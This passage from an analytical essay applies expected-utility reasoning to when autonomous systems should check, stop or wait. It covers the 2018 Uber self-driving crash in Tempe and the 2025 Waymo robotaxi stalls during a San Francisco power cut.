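| Check in safety, then decide | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Check while exposed to the harm | 9 | −9.2 | 5.4 |

In the last row, a harmful change has a 20 per cent chance of causing the full loss of 50 during the check. Checking is still best, but if the probability of a harmful change rose above about 0.38, the agent should stop instead. With a safe check, checking would remain best until that probability passed 0.875. If the probability were below about 0.02, the agent should continue without checking.

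The calculation explains why exploring was the right response in the terminal tests. Looking at a log file used one of 32 turns and risked nothing, and the models that adapted best took only about two extra turns on average. Repeating a blocked command, by contrast, seldom yields new information.

These numbers are hard to obtain when the agent does not understand the change. The loss of 50 represents harm that the agent may be unable to describe, and the chance that a check finds the cause is a discovery probability, which is hard to estimate. A designer can still set limits in advance, for example by letting the agent explore only with actions it can undo.

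Stopping may also be less safe than assumed in the table. Doctor and colleagues describe what happens when engineers move an underwater vehicle's planning software from a simple simulator to the sea. Noisy sensor readings never quite match the software's model, so it constantly reports discrepancies and can get stuck replanning. Meanwhile the vehicle freezes, drifts off course and may lose contact with its operators. The engineers addressed this by grouping similar readings, so that the software stopped treating every small difference as a change.

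The tests differ in how they score a safe retreat. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent 1 for winning a simulated mission, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and justifiably aborting, and 0 for failing. An agent maximising this score should continue whenever its chance of winning exceeds 50 per cent. But a failure can include friendly casualties, and if it scored −4 instead of 0, the agent would need a chance above 90 per cent. In the terminal tests, an agent that stops and reports an obstacle it cannot identify scores zero, the same as one that carries on and gets the task wrong, so training on that score does not reward a model for learning when to stop.

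## The 2018 Tempe crash: a missing hypothesis and a one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. The failed prediction came from a gap in the software's model, like the gaps that testers created in the previous section. Designers had chosen the delay as a way to handle alarms that might be false.

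### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The main source is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the car's records to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
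| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
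| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, with no room to steer around it; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | the operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from about 45 mph, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction.

### A path missing from the model

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue in that lane. It did not assign any class the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

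Before the NTSB's final report, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described the software as unable to classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. The final report described a narrower gap, in which the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian elsewhere but could still project a crossing path from the pedestrian's speed if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. While it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, no amount of data could raise the probability that she was crossing, because it did not consider crossing paths for those classes.

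The software had a second fault, which would have caused trouble even if crossing had been on the list. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Suppose a tracker gives "crossing" an initial probability of 0.01, and each sideways movement it records is five times as likely if the person is crossing as if she is not. After four such records, the probability is 0.86. If the tracker starts afresh after every record, the probability never rises above 0.05. If the initial probability is zero, it stays at zero. The NTSB does not describe Uber's software as using Bayes' rule, but the example shows why the software needed both the crossing hypothesis and the object's earlier positions.

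The class "other" covered anything the software could not identify. The software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. This catch-all class therefore did little good, because its prediction was as definite as the prediction for a familiar object and implied less danger than the software had grounds to assume. A designer could instead have made the car slow down for an unidentified object near its path.

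The software had no representation of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, which is different from giving that possibility a low probability. Uber's staff knew that it happened. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber could therefore have found the missing hypothesis without a theory of awareness growth. It needed to add what its staff already knew to the model, or to manage the risk of leaving it out.

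### What the car would do in an emergency

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed any planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The NTSB found that the operator received no alert when the suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that she did.

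If the danger remained after one second and the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If it could no longer avoid the collision, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Hard braking must have been rare under this rule. A situation counted as an emergency only if it exceeded the limits, and a collision is usually harder to avoid after another second of approach. The car would therefore brake hard mainly when the hazard had eased during that second, for instance because a person had changed direction. In most real emergencies, the rule left the response entirely to the operator.

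The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began and less than 4 metres away when it ended a second later. The next table gives estimates of the car's speed at that point if it had started braking as soon as suppression began. The estimates account for the fact that the car was already slowing gently, and they assume that the brakes respond without lag.

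| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Within Uber's two limits | about 30 mph |
| Same maximum, but reached four times as quickly | about 22 mph |
| Full force at once, at the 0.92 g police measured there | stops about a metre short |

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because there was also a limit on how quickly braking could build up. But the energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so an impact at 30 mph would have had about 40 per cent less energy than one at 39 mph. A rule that brakes hard only to prevent a collision treats impacts at 39 and 22 mph as equally bad. This is a mistake about utilities, so a better estimate of the probability of a collision would not correct it.

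### When to brake on an uncertain alarm

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the delay because it was concerned that its software would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not attribute these collisions to false alarms, but a needless hard stop in traffic can cause the same kind of collision.

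Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that braking at once would avoid, and C the cost of braking for a false alarm. Braking at once has the higher expected utility when

*p* × H > (1 − *p*) × C, or equivalently *p* > C / (C + H).

H depends on the probability *q* that the operator takes over in time, because automatic braking makes a difference only if she doesn't. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and braking at once would avoid 100 units if the operator did nothing. Then H = (1 − *q*) × 100.

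| Chance that the operator takes over in time, *q* | Harm avoided, H | Brake if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 | 34 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.010 |

With a nearly perfect operator, the car should wait unless the hazard is more likely than not to be real. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, so *q* could not have been higher than 0.66, even if she had always reacted in time when looking up. At that value, a 3 per cent chance of a real hazard is enough to justify braking. A death is surely more than a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, and using a higher ratio would lower all three thresholds.

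Misjudging *p* can also reverse the decision. If the true probability is 0.20 and *q* is 0.66, the car should brake, but software that puts the probability at 0.02 will wait. For most of the approach, Uber's software predicted paths for Herzberg that did not meet the car's. This amounts to setting *p* to zero, and then no value of H makes braking worthwhile. The missing hypothesis therefore affected the decision long before action suppression did.

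By the time the software registered an emergency, the operator's inaction was also evidence. Suppose the hazard is real with probability 0.20, the operator is watching the road with probability 0.66, and a watching operator would already have reacted to a real hazard with probability 0.9. If she has done nothing, the probability of a real hazard falls to about 0.09, since a watching operator would also do nothing about a false alarm. But if the hazard is real, the probability that she is watching is now only 0.16. H is then at least 84 and the threshold is about 0.012, well below 0.09, so the car should still brake. Uber's rule relied on the operator when, if the hazard was real, she was unlikely to be watching.

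The car could have collected another second of data while braking. This weakens the strongest argument for waiting, which is that the extra data might show the alarm was false. Even under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, one second of braking would have slowed the car by about 6 mph, and the software could have released the brakes if the hazard disappeared. This would have made false alarms less disruptive without giving up the whole second of braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that suppression, combined with a design that would not brake merely to soften an impact, left too few other protections.

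### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The car already had one of those protections. Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

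Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's software registered the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next.

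These results came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the test car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before impact.

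### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up from the final glance about one second before impact.

Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This may be too low, because it seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes. The car would cover only about 21 metres while stopping, a distance it would otherwise travel in about 1.1 seconds, so an attentive driver could probably have started braking later and still stopped in time.

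The NTSB also listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

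These findings explain why *q* was lower than the design required. The designers of ACAS X had modelled pilots who respond late or not at all, but Uber's emergency rule depended on an operator who was always ready. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew from two people to one. It seldom checked the video of its operators, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, which should have made it doubt that they were always attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when failures are rare, so *q* may fall as the software improves. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

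The NTSB's findings do not assign legal fault. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The software could now assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact and let braking build up four times as quickly. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also restored the second operator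 and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. This is good evidence that Uber had repaired the known faults, but weak evidence that the software would handle another situation missing from its model, because the engineers already knew what this test contained. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but the result covered only speeds up to 25 mph and Uber had made many other changes too, so it does not show how much harm false alarms would have done at 45 mph.

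In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division to the self-driving start-up Aurora Innovation. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26 per cent stake (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). Crowe (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*, described the sale as the end of Uber's efforts to develop self-driving cars in-house.

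## The 2025 San Francisco power cut: waiting for a remote answer

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe. When the software has low confidence about how to proceed, it can stop the car and request advice from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many cars to request advice at once that some stood in the road waiting for an answer, and stalled cars blocked buses and emergency crews.

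A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation caused the outage. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m., peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city.

### Waymo's account

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Three days after the power cut, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, however, the software sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The assistant does not drive the car, and the software can reject the advice.

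A Waymo car that has asked for confirmation waits until a remote assistant answers, according to the company's January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026). The company reported no notable trouble at dark traffic signals during the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

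Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for confirmation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had refused to give the number at a conference with the regulator three weeks earlier.

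### What the city recorded

The city's transport agency replied in February, also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stalled Waymo cars blocked seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes, and delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

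These records conflict with Waymo's account in two places. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, before the surge that Waymo dates to 5 p.m. At least one car was therefore causing trouble early on, though one incident does not show that requests were already piling up. The largest number of reports also came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes a text in which Waymo's co-chief executive told the mayor that the reported locations had cleared before 7 p.m.

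The SFMTA figures have limits too. City staff were busy with the emergency and recorded only some of the incidents. The agency also acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported afterwards that staff or first responders had retrieved cars by hand at least 63 times. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

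### What outside experts thought had failed

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts first suspected the outage had cut the cars' mobile connections. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility, as well as the possibilities that the cars had rejected the advice they received or that Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. He added that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests could matter as well as how many they answered.

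Waymo's explanation suggests that the queue caused the wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between a car and an assistant as 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Delays that short would add less than a second to the wait. But these medians cover the whole service and do not measure how well the network performed that night.

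Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the driving software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, thought the cars could have avoided the jams by crossing without the extra check. The proposals differ in how much they rely on a car's decisions under uncertainty, and comparing them requires estimating the value of a confirmation.

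### The price of asking

A request for confirmation has a value of information like any other observation, and the car pays for it in delay. This delay is not deliberation time, because the car is waiting for someone else's judgement. Asking has the higher expected utility when

(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × L > *c* × W,

where *e*₀ is the probability of an error if the car crosses on its own judgement, *e*₁ is the probability after an answer, L is the harm an error does, *c* is the cost of each second of waiting and W is the expected wait in seconds.

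Suppose that asking for a remote answer cuts the car's chance of an error from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that the loss is 1,000 from an error and 0.1 from each second of waiting. The answer is then worth 0.008 × 1,000 = 8, so asking is worthwhile if the wait is shorter than 80 seconds. The car has a net gain of 7 if it waits ten seconds and a net loss of 52 if it waits ten minutes.

### When every car has the same question

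In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be ample if the cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each car needs an assistant for one minute in every hundred. Then an average of 30 cars need help at any moment, and the number almost never reaches 70. If a power cut raises the need to one minute in ten for 829 of the cars, the average rises to about 105, and the staff can't keep up. These rates are invented, because no company has disclosed the real ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies questioned refused to say how often their cars need help.

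When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts. If staff answer 30 requests a minute and receive 60 a minute for ten minutes, 300 are left waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes. The wait passes the break-even point of 80 seconds 80 seconds into the surge. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the ten minutes, the queue shrinks by 10 a minute and takes another half an hour to clear.

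A car that wrongly assumes the wait is always ten seconds will join this queue every time. It could correct that assumption from its own experience. Suppose an answer normally has a one in ten chance of arriving each second, but one request in a thousand falls in a surge and takes ten minutes. After 30 seconds of silence, the probability of a surge is about 2 per cent, and after 60 seconds it is 36 per cent. Each further second of waiting adds a loss of 0.1, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of an answer in that second is above 1 in 80. The chance falls below that after about 84 seconds, and the car should then cross by itself, provided that crossing is no more dangerous than it was at the start.

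Even an accurate forecast of the wait does not solve the fleet's problem. The next table compares four rules during the ten-minute surge, when 600 cars reach a dark signal and are unsure. Gains are relative to every car crossing on its own judgement. The last rule assumes that requests arrive evenly.

| Rule | Requests | Harm from errors avoided | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
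| No car asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every car asks | 600 | 4,800 | 18,000 | −13,200 |
| A car asks if its own wait is under 80 seconds | 340 | 2,720 | 2,400 | 320 |
| A dispatcher lets every second car ask | 300 | 2,400 | almost 0 | almost 2,400 |

Under the third rule, each car correctly maximises its own expected utility, but its calculation leaves out the extra wait its request causes for the cars behind it. The queue therefore grows until the wait reaches 80 seconds, when the benefit of an answer no longer exceeds the loss from waiting. The dispatcher does better by keeping the queue empty, even though half the cars get no help. This supports Smith's suggestion that a fleet needs to be managed as one system rather than as independent cars.

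The table probably understates the harm of waiting, because it uses the same figure, 0.1 a second, for every stopped car. Stopping can be cautious for one car, since traffic can usually get round it, but when the whole fleet does it, several cars can block a junction and delay everyone behind them, including any ambulance. A resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home, and a quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one car.

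Waymo's hotline for emergency services failed at the same time. The company told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to first responders. The hotline, which the city needed for clearing stalled cars, was therefore least available when the most cars had stalled.

### The case for keeping confirmation

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment. This was reasonable while the company did not yet know its cars' error rate. If it starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the expected error rate after *n* crossings without an error is 1 / (*n* + 2). After 8 crossings this is 10 per cent, and at the costs above a car should wait up to 16 minutes for an answer. After 98 crossings it is 1 per cent, which gives the limit of 80 seconds. After 498 it is 0.2 per cent, the same as with an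 answer, so asking has no benefit.

The 7,000 crossings in San Francisco don't establish the rate. Waymo's total doesn't separate the crossings that a remote assistant had confirmed from the rest. The cars request confirmation when the software is unsure, so the junctions where they did so were probably harder than average. A low error rate at the easier junctions would be weak evidence of what would have happened at the harder ones if the cars had stopped requesting confirmation.

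The harm of an error matters just as much. If that harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, an answer is worth 80 and a car should wait more than 13 minutes for it. Having every car ask would then produce a net gain of 30,000, the best of the four results in the table. Someone who thinks a wrong move at a dark junction is likely to kill a pedestrian can therefore accept the analysis and still want the cars to wait. The choice depends mainly on how the danger of crossing compares with that of a blocked street, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

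Other incidents show that Waymo's cars can move when they should wait. In a recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo said that its cars had passed stopped school buses because the software wrongly classified them as blocking another vehicle and moved them to clear its path. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo announced another recall in November 2026. A car had been following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer, and the car then had a collision. Officers also direct traffic by hand during power cuts.

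Remote answers can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Such errors raise *e*₁ and reduce the value of asking. Hurried staff might make more of them during a surge, when the wait is also longest.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" when they meet dark lights.

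The regional flag adds to the cars' model the missing fact that many of them face the same problem for the same reason. It reduces the number of requests, so it works without extra staff. But the cars, which had all tended to stop, will now all tend to go. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car will make that mistake without a human check. The school bus fault was similarly shared, because a single software release introduced it across the fleet.

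The alert should help Waymo act sooner than it did in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony that Waymo delayed because it wanted to get its passengers to their destinations and because the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power were too optimistic. An alert about requests does not remove either reason, but it gives staff evidence that does not depend on the forecasts.

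A flag for power cuts also covers only one shared cause. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several stalled on flooded roads. The fleet had by then grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would be covering 64 cars instead of 43. At the March hearing, the company declined to say when it would expand its capacity. SFMTA has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city.

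An earthquake could knock out the traffic signals and the mobile network together, so neither a flag nor an answer would reach the cars. They would need a fallback that needs no outside help, such as pulling out of traffic before waiting. In the illustration, if waiting at the kerb loses 0.01 a second instead of 0.1, a car can wait 800 seconds for an answer worth 8, so even the ten-minute queue would be acceptable. This works only if the car pulls over while there is still room, because a car stuck in a jammed junction may have nowhere to go.
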